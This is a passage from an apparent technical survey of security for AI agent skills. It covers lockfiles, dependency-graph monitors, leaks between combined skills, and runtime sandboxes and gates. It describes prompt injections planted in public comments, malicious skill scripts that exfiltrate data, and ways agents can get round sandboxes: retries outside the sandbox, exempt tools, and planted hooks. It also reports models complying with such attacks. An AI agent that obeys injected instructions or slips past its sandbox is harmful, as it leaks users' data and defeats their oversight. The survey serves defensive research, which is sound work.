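A working hash check solves part of this problem. Let *h*(*F*) be the hash of the files *F*. With a good hash function, nobody can feasibly find two different sets of files with the same hash. If the agent calculates *h*(*F*₁) just before running the skill and it equals *h*(*F*₀), the files are the ones the analyser checked, so *I*(*F*₁) = *I*(*F*₀) ⊑ *D*.

A lockfile extends this to several packages. It lists the exact version of each skill and each package the skills depend on, usually with a hash for each, so that every later installation produces the same files. Neither a hash nor a lockfile prevents changes to content that a skill fetches when it runs.

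| What changes after the check | Does a verified lockfile catch it? |
|---|---|
| SKILL.md or a script in the skill's directory | yes |
| A software library listed with its hash | yes |
| A library whose version the script chooses when it runs | no |
| Instructions on a web page | no |
| An online service that keeps the same address | no |

A lockfile would not have protected users from AIR's skill, because the package never changed. A user who locked the Paperclip copies on 5 July would have kept the harmless files, but one who locked them on 12 July would have kept the malicious ones. A hash shows only that the files haven't changed, so someone still has to check them at the start and before each update. Refusing all updates isn't a good alternative, because users would also miss security fixes.

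An author could copy the outside instructions into the skill's directory, where the analyser can read them and the hash covers them. This would have removed the opening that AIR used. But the copy goes out of date, and copying doesn't work for information that must come from outside, such as today's exchange rates.

### ClosureBound

In *Versioned Transitive Dependency-Closure Binding and Operation-Time Effect Governance for Agent Skills*, Zhu and Wang (2026) propose tying a user's permission to everything a skill depends on and checking that permission at the moment of use. Their system, ClosureBound, is a monitor that stands between the agent and any action with a lasting effect, such as a payment or a message.

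Their main example is a skill that pays invoices. A user authorises version 1.3 of the skill to make one payment to a particular vendor. The skill relies on a second skill for bank transfers, a software package for account numbers, and the bank's online service. The invoice skill is unchanged and its signature is still valid, but the agent picks up a newer version of the bank-transfer skill that changes the recipient. A hash of the invoice skill's directory would still match, and the user's permission would then apply to a payment they never approved.

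ClosureBound represents the skill and its dependencies as a graph. Each node is a file, a set of instructions, another skill, a package, a tool, an AI model or an online service, and each link records how one uses another. A skill that runs a package only through a sandboxed helper is safer than one that runs the same package directly, and the links show this difference, which a list of parts would not. The monitor calculates a single hash, ρ, from the whole graph.

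When the user grants permission, the monitor stores the current hash, ρ₀, and a set *A* of permitted effects, with limits on matters such as the recipient and the time. Immediately before an effect *e* becomes permanent, it rebuilds the graph and calculates a new hash, ρₜ. Among other conditions, it requires

ρₜ = ρ₀ and *e* ∈ *A*.

If the bank-transfer skill has changed, the hashes differ, and the monitor refuses the payment or requests new permission. The second condition covers the possibility that the agent might bypass the approved tool and make the same payment by running a shell command or clicking through the bank's website. ClosureBound translates each route into a common description of its effect, including who pays whom and how much, so that one limit applies to all of them.

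Zhu and Wang prove that permission cannot carry over to a changed set of dependencies, but the proof assumes that the graph contains everything that could influence the effect, which is a large assumption for a skill written in prose. They explicitly exclude the problem of finding every dependency in arbitrary text or code. ClosureBound could have caught AIR's change to the web page if its graph had included the page and a hash of the page's contents. An instruction to consult "the current documentation", with no address, would give ClosureBound nothing to include in the graph in advance. It is meant to refuse when a known dependency is unresolved, but it can't do so for one it hasn't detected.

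Online services are difficult for a similar reason, because an operator can replace the software behind an address without changing the address. The monitor can detect this only if it receives trustworthy evidence of which version is running. ClosureBound also doesn't judge whether the original set of dependencies was safe. If the user approves a malicious skill, an unchanged hash shows only that the skill hasn't changed since approval.

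The evidence so far concerns the mechanism rather than real attacks. A small implementation, with no live AI model, gave the expected result in 40 prepared cases. An automated search of 84,608 possible system states found no violation of the system's rules. Deliberately weakened versions did violate them, which suggests that the removed conditions were necessary.

Zhu and Wang also examined 549 public skills from two repositories to see how easily software could find their dependencies. Of the 526 that had files besides SKILL.md, only 21 named all those files in full. By another measure, 67 skills had links leading outside their own directories. None listed its dependencies in the header, as the standard has no field for them. A monitor would therefore have to work out most dependencies itself, and a cautious one would often ask users to approve harmless changes.

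### Two confined skills and one leak

Even with perfect control over changes, reviewers would still be assuming that each skill can be judged alone. Suppose a user installs the currency converter and, from another author, the version of the invoice skill that has its own exchange rates. Both pass the violation check, and neither can send the user's files to a stranger by itself.

| Resource | Invoice skill | Currency converter | Both installed |
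|---|---|---|---|
| Filesystem | READ | NONE | READ |
| Network | NONE | READ | READ |
| The other six | NONE | NONE | NONE |

An agent with both skills can read an invoice with one and make a web request with the other. Information can pass between them because everything the model reads goes into the same conversation. If the converter's instructions ask for a description of each amount, the agent may include the customer's name and bank details. The converter needs only READ access to send these to its author's server.

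A sandbox that enforced each skill's declaration separately wouldn't necessarily stop this. The invoice skill reads files and the converter contacts its server, both as declared. The data pass between them through the model's context, which is not one of SkillFortify's eight resource types.

Combining confined skills does preserve confinement in one sense. Bhardwaj's proof for a single skill handles a sequence of two pieces of code by counting the operations in both, and the same step works for two skills. Let the skills have inferred profiles *I*₁ and *I*₂ and declarations *D*₁ and *D*₂. If *I*₁ ⊑ *D*₁ and *I*₂ ⊑ *D*₂, then both inferred profiles lie within *D*₁ ⊔ *D*₂, the profile that takes the higher declared level for each resource. It follows that

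*I*₁ ⊔ *I*₂ ⊑ *D*₁ ⊔ *D*₂.

The pair is therefore confined to its combined declaration, which neither author wrote. For the invoice skill and the converter, this declaration grants READ access to both the filesystem and the network, which is exactly what the leak requires. Combining the skills does preserve confinement, but that does not prevent the leak.

Whether two skills that each obey a rule also obey it together depends on the kind of rule. If an installer sets a maximum level *P*(*r*) for each resource and both skills' declarations lie within *P*, their combination does too. But a skill that reads files and another that uses the network can each obey the rule "no skill may both read files and use the network" while their combination breaks it. No single *P* can express this rule, because the installer could prevent the combination only by forbidding file access or network access altogether.

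*When Safe Skills Collide* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) cites a general version of this result by Spera, who proved that agents unable to reach a forbidden capability separately may reach it together. The paper also cites McCullough's proof that connecting two systems that each satisfy noninterference, a stricter guarantee, can produce one that doesn't.

An attacker can exploit this by dividing an attack among several skills. In the Paperclip campaign, skills for planning and for managing agents referred the agent to the main Paperclip skill, which referred it to the malicious setup document. Some of the skills could therefore lead to the malware without containing the harmful command.

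### Ten forbidden combinations

Wang and colleagues collected 1,520 skills from ClawHub to find out how often harmless-looking skills form a risky pair. Their software, SkillReact, searched the skills' files for text patterns that suggest any of eight capabilities, such as reading files, reading credentials, starting programs or sending data over the network. They defined ten forbidden combinations of these capabilities, including reading files and sending data out.

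More than half of the skills matched a forbidden combination by themselves. The other 651 matched none, and the team treated them as individually safe. They form

651 × 650 / 2 = 211,575 pairs.

SkillReact flagged 47,075 of these pairs, or 22.25%, because the two skills together had a forbidden combination. Some pairs matched several combinations, giving 78,878 matches in all. The team sampled 20 matches from each combination, for a total of 200. Two language models assessed each match, and then a person reviewed and corrected their assessments. After weighting the results by how common each combination was, the team estimated that 18.2% of matches were genuine risks (95% confidence interval 11.3% to 27.4%) and the rest were false alarms.

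This implies about 14,400 genuine matches. Each risky pair has at least one, so at most about 6.8% of all pairs are risky. Wang and colleagues' best estimate is 4.05%, which depends on a further assumption about how matches overlap. Someone with ten typical skills has 45 pairs, for which SkillReact would produce about ten warnings. Only about two would be genuine, so that person might soon start ignoring the warnings.

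The reviewer saw the models' answers before deciding, which may have influenced the 18.2% estimate. "Genuine" means that the reviewer considered the risk plausible, not that anyone had carried out an attack. The estimate also covers only matches that SkillReact found, so it doesn't show how many risky pairs the text patterns missed.

Wang and colleagues separately tested whether models would act on a risky combination. They installed relevant skills and directly asked several models to download and run a program. Claude Haiku 4.5 began in all 39 trials and completed both steps in 36. Claude Opus 4.7 stopped after the download, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused. Newer models have since replaced these.

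In a control experiment that changed only the installed skills, the model complied with the request most often when there were none, in 17 of 18 trials. The agent already had the ability it needed without the skills, as ambient authority implies. A second skill adds danger mainly by giving the agent a reason to pass data along or take an action that the user didn't request. The combined profile would limit what the agent can reach only if something enforced it.

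Wang and colleagues recommend checking the whole set of installed skills whenever the user adds one. Their checker takes less than a millisecond per installation, but it can detect only the ten combinations on its list.

### Following data from one skill to the next

Two skills can together have a forbidden combination of capabilities even when data has no practical way to pass between them. KnotScryer, a tool described in *Detecting Insecure Compositions of Clean Agent Skills via Capability-Flow Graph Analysis* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2026), tries to exclude such pairs by looking for a path that data could take from one skill to the other.

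Its attacker is weaker than a malicious author. The attacker cannot publish a malicious skill or change what the user asks for, and can only put text in public places where a benign skill might read it. In one example, a user has a skill for inspecting projects on GitLab, a code-hosting service, and another for installing and running web projects. ClawHub had labelled both as clean. The attacker writes instructions in a public comment on a project. When the agent reads the comment through the first skill, it uses the second to install and run a project the attacker chose.

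This is another confused deputy problem, and neither skill's author did anything wrong. Checking each skill for malice would correctly find none.

KnotScryer first summarises what each skill takes in, what it produces and what effects it has. It then looks for places where the agent could pass an output *o* of one skill to an input *i* of another. It adds a link to its graph only if four conditions hold:

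- the input can accept that type of data
- the agent can see the output
- the agent can control the input
- the skills' files contain evidence for the visibility and the control

For example, the agent can see the invoice skill's summary and write the currency converter's input text, so there would be a link from the invoice skill to the converter. If the invoice skill kept its results in a private file that the agent never saw, there would be no link.

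People often install skills to pass data between them, so a link alone isn't a problem. KnotScryer searches for paths that start from private data or untrusted text and end in an operation that a security policy forbids, such as sending the data out or running a program. It excludes paths where the data are cleaned or the user explicitly authorises the operation. For each remaining path, the tool replays a marker to test whether data could travel the whole way, and a language model judges whether a realistic task would use the skills in that order.

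The team ran KnotScryer on 13,598 skills that had passed ClawHub's review and found 612 insecure chains. They then tried to exploit the chains in nine combinations of three agent programs and three models. On average, 79.2% of the chains worked. A failed attempt may mean that the chain was a false alarm, or that the model resisted that time. Fewer than half of the exploited chains worked in all three programs, and fewer than half worked with all three models, so the danger to an agent depends heavily on which program and model it uses.

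With the model GLM-5.1, 85.6% of KnotScryer's chains were exploitable, compared with 16.5% for a method that only matched labels on skills and 18.2% for one that used the graph without the later checks. The low rate for label matching fits the many false alarms that Wang and colleagues found. Knowing only what two skills can do is weak evidence of an attack, much weaker than knowing how data could move between them.

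KnotScryer achieves this by reporting far fewer cases. It found 612 chains among 13,598 skills, which form more than 92 million pairs, whereas Wang and colleagues estimated that about 4% of their pairs were risky. The two studies define risk differently. KnotScryer also limits the number of links from each output to keep the graph manageable, so it probably misses some chains. Its exploitation rate measures how many of its warnings prove correct, not what share of all insecure chains it finds, so a clean result does not guarantee that the skills are safe together.

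The paper also describes the chains as invisible to scanners that check one skill at a time, but such a scanner had labelled every skill safe in only 13.7% of them. A cautious user might have avoided many of the others by rejecting every skill without a safe label. The lack of that label on one skill doesn't mean the scanner had identified the attack, which depends on the other skill as well.

Li, Fu and colleagues suggest warning users against installing such skills together, or preventing the agent from seeing both during the same task. Keeping the skills apart would break the path but also prevent some useful work that needs both.

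Bhardwaj's delegation rule, which gives a skill no more access than the skill that called it, could help in some cases. If the invoice skill called the currency converter, the converter would lose its network access because the invoice skill has none. But in the chains KnotScryer looks for, the agent chooses the second skill after the first one finishes. Neither skill calls the other, so the rule wouldn't apply unless the agent's software also tracked where the data came from.

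## Enforcement while the skill runs

Runtime enforcement checks each action when the skill attempts it and blocks any action outside the skill's limits. Unlike an analyser, it does not have to predict what the skill will do.

### What a confining runtime needs

Bhardwaj's theorem on runtime confinement requires a sandbox that removes a skill's ambient authority, prevents it from forging capabilities and checks every action it takes. In such a sandbox, the invoice skill's script would start with access to only the invoice folder and the exchange-rate service. It could gain more access only from another program that already had that access.

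The check must cover everything a program does, not just its start. *SkillGuard* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) traces this requirement to complete mediation, a principle Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out in 1975. The paper also adopts fail-safe defaults, under which the runtime refuses any action that no rule permits.

A skill must also have no way around the check. If a runtime controls the agent's shell commands but not its built-in tool for fetching web pages, a skill that cannot reach a server through the shell can direct the agent to use the web tool instead. The runtime's rules need protection too, because a skill that can edit them can widen its access for the next session.

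The runtime must also identify which skill's declaration applies. This is easier for a script in a known directory than for an action the model takes after reading several skills.

### What current agents enforce

Claude Code has a sandbox for shell commands, which the operating system enforces on each command and every program the command starts. According to Anthropic, it is off by default. Once the user turns it on, commands can write only to the working directory, a temporary directory and any directories the user has added. When a command needs a new web domain, Claude Code normally prompts the user. The user has to change further settings to stop commands from reading the rest of the home directory, or to hide particular credentials from them.

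A skill can get around this sandbox's check in several ways. Claude Code's tools for reading files and fetching web pages follow separate permission rules, so a list of permitted domains for shell commands doesn't limit the web tool. Hooks (commands that Claude Code runs automatically at set points) and local Model Context Protocol servers have the user's full access.

By default, Claude Code also lets commands run outside the sandbox rather than halt the agent's work. If the sandbox cannot start, Claude Code runs commands without it. If a command fails inside the sandbox, the agent may retry it outside. The user usually has to approve the retry, but a rule that already allows the command also allows the retry without a prompt. Users and organisations can turn off both behaviours.

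A stronger option is to run the whole Claude Code process inside a container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's separate sandbox runtime. The same boundary then applies to file tools, hooks, local servers and shell commands. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* recommends this for unattended work, but warns that an agent with any network access can still leak data it can read. A session that can write to Claude Code's configuration files can also leave behind hooks or permission rules that take effect outside the sandbox at the next launch.

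OpenAI's Codex starts with stricter limits. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* says that network access is off by default and that an operating-system sandbox typically limits local work to the current project. A separate approval policy determines when Codex must ask the user before acting. Users can also make chosen files unreadable, but they can remove the file and network limits altogether or tell Codex never to ask.

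By Bhardwaj's account, OpenClaw offered far less in February 2026, when its skills ran with all the agent's privileges.

The limits in Claude Code and Codex apply to a session rather than to one skill's declaration. If *L*(*r*) is the session's limit for resource *r*, a sandbox with no gaps guarantees

*ℓ* ⊑ *L*(*r*), not *ℓ* ⊑ *D*(*r*).

A skill's author can't raise *L* by declaring more access, which is an advantage over a limit that the author writes. (Settings in a repository can loosen parts of Claude Code's sandbox, unless the user or an administrator has made it mandatory.) But *L* has to cover all the work in the session, so if a developer needs the network to install software packages, a skill for tidying spreadsheets can reach the same servers.

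### SkillGuard

SkillGuard enforces a declaration written for each skill. Pan and colleagues built it from hooks that existing agents support, so it requires no changes to the agent.

Each skill comes with a manifest, a file that lists the permissions the skill needs. Each entry names a capability and specifies whether SkillGuard should allow it, deny it or ask the user. An entry can also limit the capability, for example to files in the current project. Manifests can cover 21 kinds of resource, including scheduled jobs and the agent's own permission rules, which Bhardwaj's eight types leave out.

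Before each tool call, SkillGuard determines which capability the call needs and looks for a matching entry. If the entry requires confirmation, the user can allow the action once, allow it for the session or deny it. The entry's restrictions still apply when the user allows an action for the session, so agreeing to one edit in a project folder doesn't give the skill access to the rest of the disk.

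A single shell command can use many other resources, so SkillGuard has a second AI agent read the command and any project scripts it uses, then list the capabilities they will need. SkillGuard compares that list with the session's permissions before the command runs, and blocks the command if the analysis fails.

In one of the team's examples, an attacker adds a "backup" step to a skill for editing Word documents. The step calls a script that uploads the document to the attacker's server. The manifest permits file access but not sending data to websites, so SkillGuard blocks the script.

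This is static analysis at the moment of use, so unlike analysis at installation, it can examine the command the agent has written. But it still depends on a model's prediction, and the script might download another program whose behaviour the model cannot inspect. An operating-system sandbox can block that program's network connection without analysing the program.

SkillGuard also checks actions against a single set of permissions for the session. When the agent loads a skill, the skill's manifest adds entries to that set. If the invoice skill adds file access and the currency converter adds network access, the session appears to have both, a combination that lets the two skills leak an invoice together.

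### How well SkillGuard worked

Pan and colleagues tested SkillGuard on 50 skills from SkillInject, a benchmark that pairs safe skills with versions containing an added attack. Each attack came in an obvious form and in a contextual form that blended into the skill's normal instructions. The team ran both forms on three agents, and a language model judged whether each attack succeeded. Each pair of numbers in the table gives the result without SkillGuard, then with it.

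| Agent and model | Successful contextual attacks | Successful obvious attacks | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39 → 27 of 50 | 28 → 18 of 50 | 39 → 39 of 42 |
| Codex CLI, GPT-5.4-mini | 12 → 3 of 50 | 24 → 7 of 50 | 40 → 32 of 41 |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 → 1 of 50 | 3 → 2 of 50 | 29 → 29 of 41 |
| All three | 53 → 31 of 150 | 55 → 27 of 150 | 108 → 100 of 124 |

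SkillGuard cut successful attacks from 108 to 58, stopping a little under half of them. The benefit varied greatly between agents. Claude Code with Haiku rarely carried out the attacks even without SkillGuard, partly because it was cautious and partly because it often failed at complicated tasks. Successful attacks on it fell from five to three, which is too small a change to show much about SkillGuard's effect.

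Many of the attacks that enforcement did not stop used permissions the skill needed for its ordinary work. One told an email skill to forward every message in the inbox to an outside address "for monitoring", and the manifest already allowed the skill to send email. Another told the document skill to replace politically sensitive words, which requires the same access as any other edit.

Pan and colleagues call their results a lower bound on SkillGuard's protection because the tests automatically approved every request for a permission in the manifest, whereas a real user might refuse a suspicious one. That is true if users refuse the right requests, but they might also refuse legitimate ones, which would reduce the number of completed tasks.

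The test also favors the defense in a more important way, because the researchers wrote the manifests themselves from the safe versions of the skills. This is a fair model of an attacker who tampers with a safe skill but cannot change its manifest. But a malicious author could declare permission to send data to websites, and the document skill's backup script would then run.

Only Codex lost functionality, completing eight fewer tasks. That is a fifth of the tasks it had completed before, though the paper describes the decrease as slight. The manifests probably caused the decrease by leaving out access that Codex needed, though SkillGuard may also have misjudged some commands.

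SkillGuard increased the number of tokens the agents processed by 24.7% on average. Its effect on run time depended on how an agent reacted to a refusal. Codex looked for another way to do the task, and its average run grew from 190 to 365 seconds. Gemini CLI also retried, and its average rose from 258 to 343 seconds. Claude Code tended to stop, which cut its average from 338 to 193 seconds. These times come from runs with attacks in them, so they don't show how much SkillGuard would slow a benign skill that triggered no refusals.

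### Repairing the skill

SkillScope changes the skill instead of the agent. After finding an action that goes beyond some users' requests, it rewrites the skill so that the action happens only when a request calls for it. A skill that always sends its report to Telegram would then do so only if the user asked.

For an instruction, Wu and colleagues' tool adds the condition to SKILL.md in ordinary prose. For code, it splits the script into parts, such as one that produces a report and one that sends it, and adds instructions about when to run each. Wu and colleagues keep the condition in prose because a fixed test in a script would miss some of the ways users can phrase the same request.

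The team applied this to the 95 over-privileged skills that SkillScope had correctly identified in its labelled test set. Afterwards, 13 of them still took at least one over-privileged action, and the total number of such actions fell from 279 to 31. The team then ran the repaired skills on four commercial agents.

| Agent | Over-privileged actions remaining, of 279 |
|---|---|
| Trae | 27 |
| Codex | 29 |
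| Claude Code | 34 |
| Cursor | 38 |

The reduction of 86% to 90% may overstate the effect of the repairs. The 279 actions come from the team's own test environment, and the team did not run the original skills on each agent for comparison. A cautious agent might have refused some of the actions without any repair.

The repairs did little damage to legitimate work. All 249 test tasks still succeeded, though 13 gave a different result. When the team instead removed the over-privileged actions, only 144 tasks succeeded, so many of those actions were necessary for some requests.

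Wu and colleagues give two reasons for the remaining failures. In some skills, the agent overlooked the new condition among the surrounding instructions. In others, the tool did not fully separate the unwanted code from the rest of the script. Any repair of this kind risks an overlooked condition, because it reduces what the skill tells the agent to do without restricting the agent's access, so nothing blocks the action if the model doesn't follow the condition.

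### Metere's gate on tool calls

Metere puts the check between the model and its tools. Each time the model calls a tool, a gate determines which capability *c* the call needs and allows the call only if the skill declared that capability (*c* ∈ *D*). The decision does not depend on why the model made the call, so hidden instructions cannot make an agent send a payment through the gate if the skill declared only web search.

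Metere describes the gate as a refinement type, which is an ordinary data type with a condition attached, such as "a whole number between 0 and 255". Here the condition is that the call's capability appears in the declaration. This has to be tested while the agent runs, because the model writes the call during the session. Metere's released code works this way, and raises an error when it receives an undeclared call. Metere's conclusion that an undeclared call becomes a compile-time error, caught before the program runs, therefore cannot be quite right. At compile time, a type checker can prove that the agent's software will always test a call before passing it on.

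Metere also derives a limit on how much information a misled model can leak through the gate. If the declaration lists |*D*| capabilities, each call has |*D*| + 1 possible outcomes, counting refusal, and so carries at most

log₂(|*D*| + 1) bits.

For an invoice skill with two capabilities, the formula gives about 1.6 bits per call. But it counts only which capability a call uses, not what the call contains. A single permitted web request can carry hundreds of bits in its URL, such as a customer's name and bank details, so the formula gives no useful limit on exfiltration.

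The gate doesn't check what scripts do as they run. If the model makes a permitted call to run one, the script can open its own connections without making another tool call. Metere relies on static analysis of the skill's scripts to catch such connections.

### The bounded search and the combined theorem

Metere's third method concerns the agent's log, which the runtime keeps. Every change to the outside world should match an approved action in the log, and every approved action that ran should match a change. A mismatch might mean that something happened without approval. The runtime compares changes with approved actions about every 100 tool calls. Metere's method searches in advance for any sequence of calls, up to that length, that would produce a mismatch.

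The difficulty is the number of sequences. With ten declared capabilities and one symbol for anything undeclared, there are 11 possibilities at each step. Metere gives eight calls as a practical length for an exhaustive search:

11⁸ = 214,358,881 ≈ 2.1 × 10⁸ sequences.

A computer can work through these easily. For the full interval of 100 calls, the number is

11¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁰⁴,

which no computer could ever list. A short declaration doesn't help enough. Metere's worked example has three capabilities, and 4¹⁰⁰ is still about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰.

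In that example, Metere reports that a search to 100 calls took a few seconds and found no mismatch. This was possible because the search used Z3, a solver that uses logical formulas to check many sequences at once. The released code has no such solver and lists sequences one by one, so it cannot complete an exhaustive search to 100 calls for a skill like this one. Its results support the claim only for much shorter sessions.

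Proof by induction may be a better tool than search because it would not need a bound on session length. If one can prove that no single step, from any state, changes the world without a matching record, the same is true of a session of any length.

Metere's combined theorem joins the methods together. Let *T* be the capabilities that the model's tool calls use and *E* those that the scripts use. The gate ensures that *T* ⊆ *D*, and sound static analysis ensures that *E* ⊆ *D*. Therefore

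*T* ∪ *E* ⊆ *D*,

and the whole skill stays within its declaration. The bounded search and the runtime's regular comparison add assurance about the log, but this step of the proof doesn't need them.

The theorem is flawed as stated because Metere's definition of containment counts every call the model attempts, including those the gate refuses. A model might attempt anything, and a single refused call would violate the definition even though the gate had worked. The theorem holds if the definition counts only the actions that take place.

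The larger weakness is the assumption that static analysis is sound, because Metere's pattern-matching scanner isn't. A runtime could avoid this assumption by running scripts in an operating-system sandbox with limits set from *D*. The gate would then check the model's tool calls, and the sandbox would check everything the scripts did. That would come close to the runtime in Bhardwaj's theorem, as long as the gate or the sandbox covered every tool and helper program.

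### What full enforcement leaves

Metere names three risks that would remain even if the runtime had no gaps. The first is that the model can include private data in an ordinary message without using any tool. This matters little if only the user reads the message, but an agent may also answer customers or post in a shared channel. Metere suggests scanning messages for sensitive data before the agent sends them.

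What the user approved can also change before the agent acts. Suppose a user approves the upload of a report, and another program replaces the file's contents before the upload. The agent uses the capability she approved on the file she named, but sends contents she didn't approve. A log can reveal the change later if it records the file's contents as well as its name.

Attackers can also persuade a user to approve an action. A skill can instruct the agent to describe an unusual request as a routine setup step, and a user who has clicked through many prompts may not look closely. In ClawHavoc, attackers used fake prerequisites to get users to run the installation command themselves. Claude Code's sandbox offers little protection against this, because commands that users type at Claude Code's shell prompt usually run outside the sandbox.

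The most important remaining risk is probably misuse of access that the user or the declaration properly granted. The malicious invoice script sends bank details to the same server that supplies exchange rates, and even a perfect sandbox would allow this. Two skills can also cooperate while each uses only its own declared access, as when the invoice skill reads a file and the currency converter sends its contents, although Metere lists cooperation between skills among the attacks that the gate eliminates.

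Pan and colleagues suggest limiting network permissions to named domains. This would stop a skill from sending data to an unfamiliar server, but it wouldn't stop the attack in their email example, because a message to the attacker goes through the same email service as any other. The runtime would also need to limit who can receive email, as ClosureBound does for payments. Limits this specific have to be based on what the user wants, which the user may not have stated.

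A second model can judge some of these cases. Codex can send approval requests to a reviewing agent, which should block attempts to send private data to untrusted destinations. But according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, actions that the sandbox already permits go ahead without review, so the reviewer checks attempts to exceed the granted access but not misuse of that access.

### Costs and gains

Enforcement while a skill runs gives protection that a check at installation cannot, because it does not depend on when the files were last checked. In the Paperclip campaign, a sandbox that blocked reads outside the project and connections to unlisted servers would have stopped the malware from collecting credentials and sending them out, provided the agent ran the program inside the sandbox.

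Repeated prompts are the most visible drawback of enforcement while the skill runs. Anthropic warns of "approval fatigue", in which people who approve requests all day pay less attention to each one. Asking about every command can therefore make user approval a weaker safeguard. A boundary set in advance reduces the number of prompts, because the agent can work freely inside it and ask only when it needs to go further. But nobody reviews what happens inside the boundary, so a wide one lets a malicious skill do a lot without being checked.

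Some tools don't work in a sandbox. Claude Code lets users exempt them, but an exempt command runs with the user's full access. A broad exemption for a program such as Docker, which runs software in containers, covers everything that program can do. If the program reads instructions from a project file, the agent can write instructions there and have the program run them outside the sandbox.

Strict enforcement of declarations would also break many legitimate skills at first. If developers responded by declaring more than their skills need, the declarations would reliably limit what each skill could access, but many would be too broad to offer much protection.

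An installation check can make enforcement easier by supplying the limits. An analyser could draft a profile for each skill from its files, and the user or her employer could remove anything that seemed excessive before the runtime enforced it. Enforcement would also make the analyser's mistakes less dangerous, because the runtime would block any operation the analyser had missed and show the user an error or a prompt, rather than allow access that nobody knew about.
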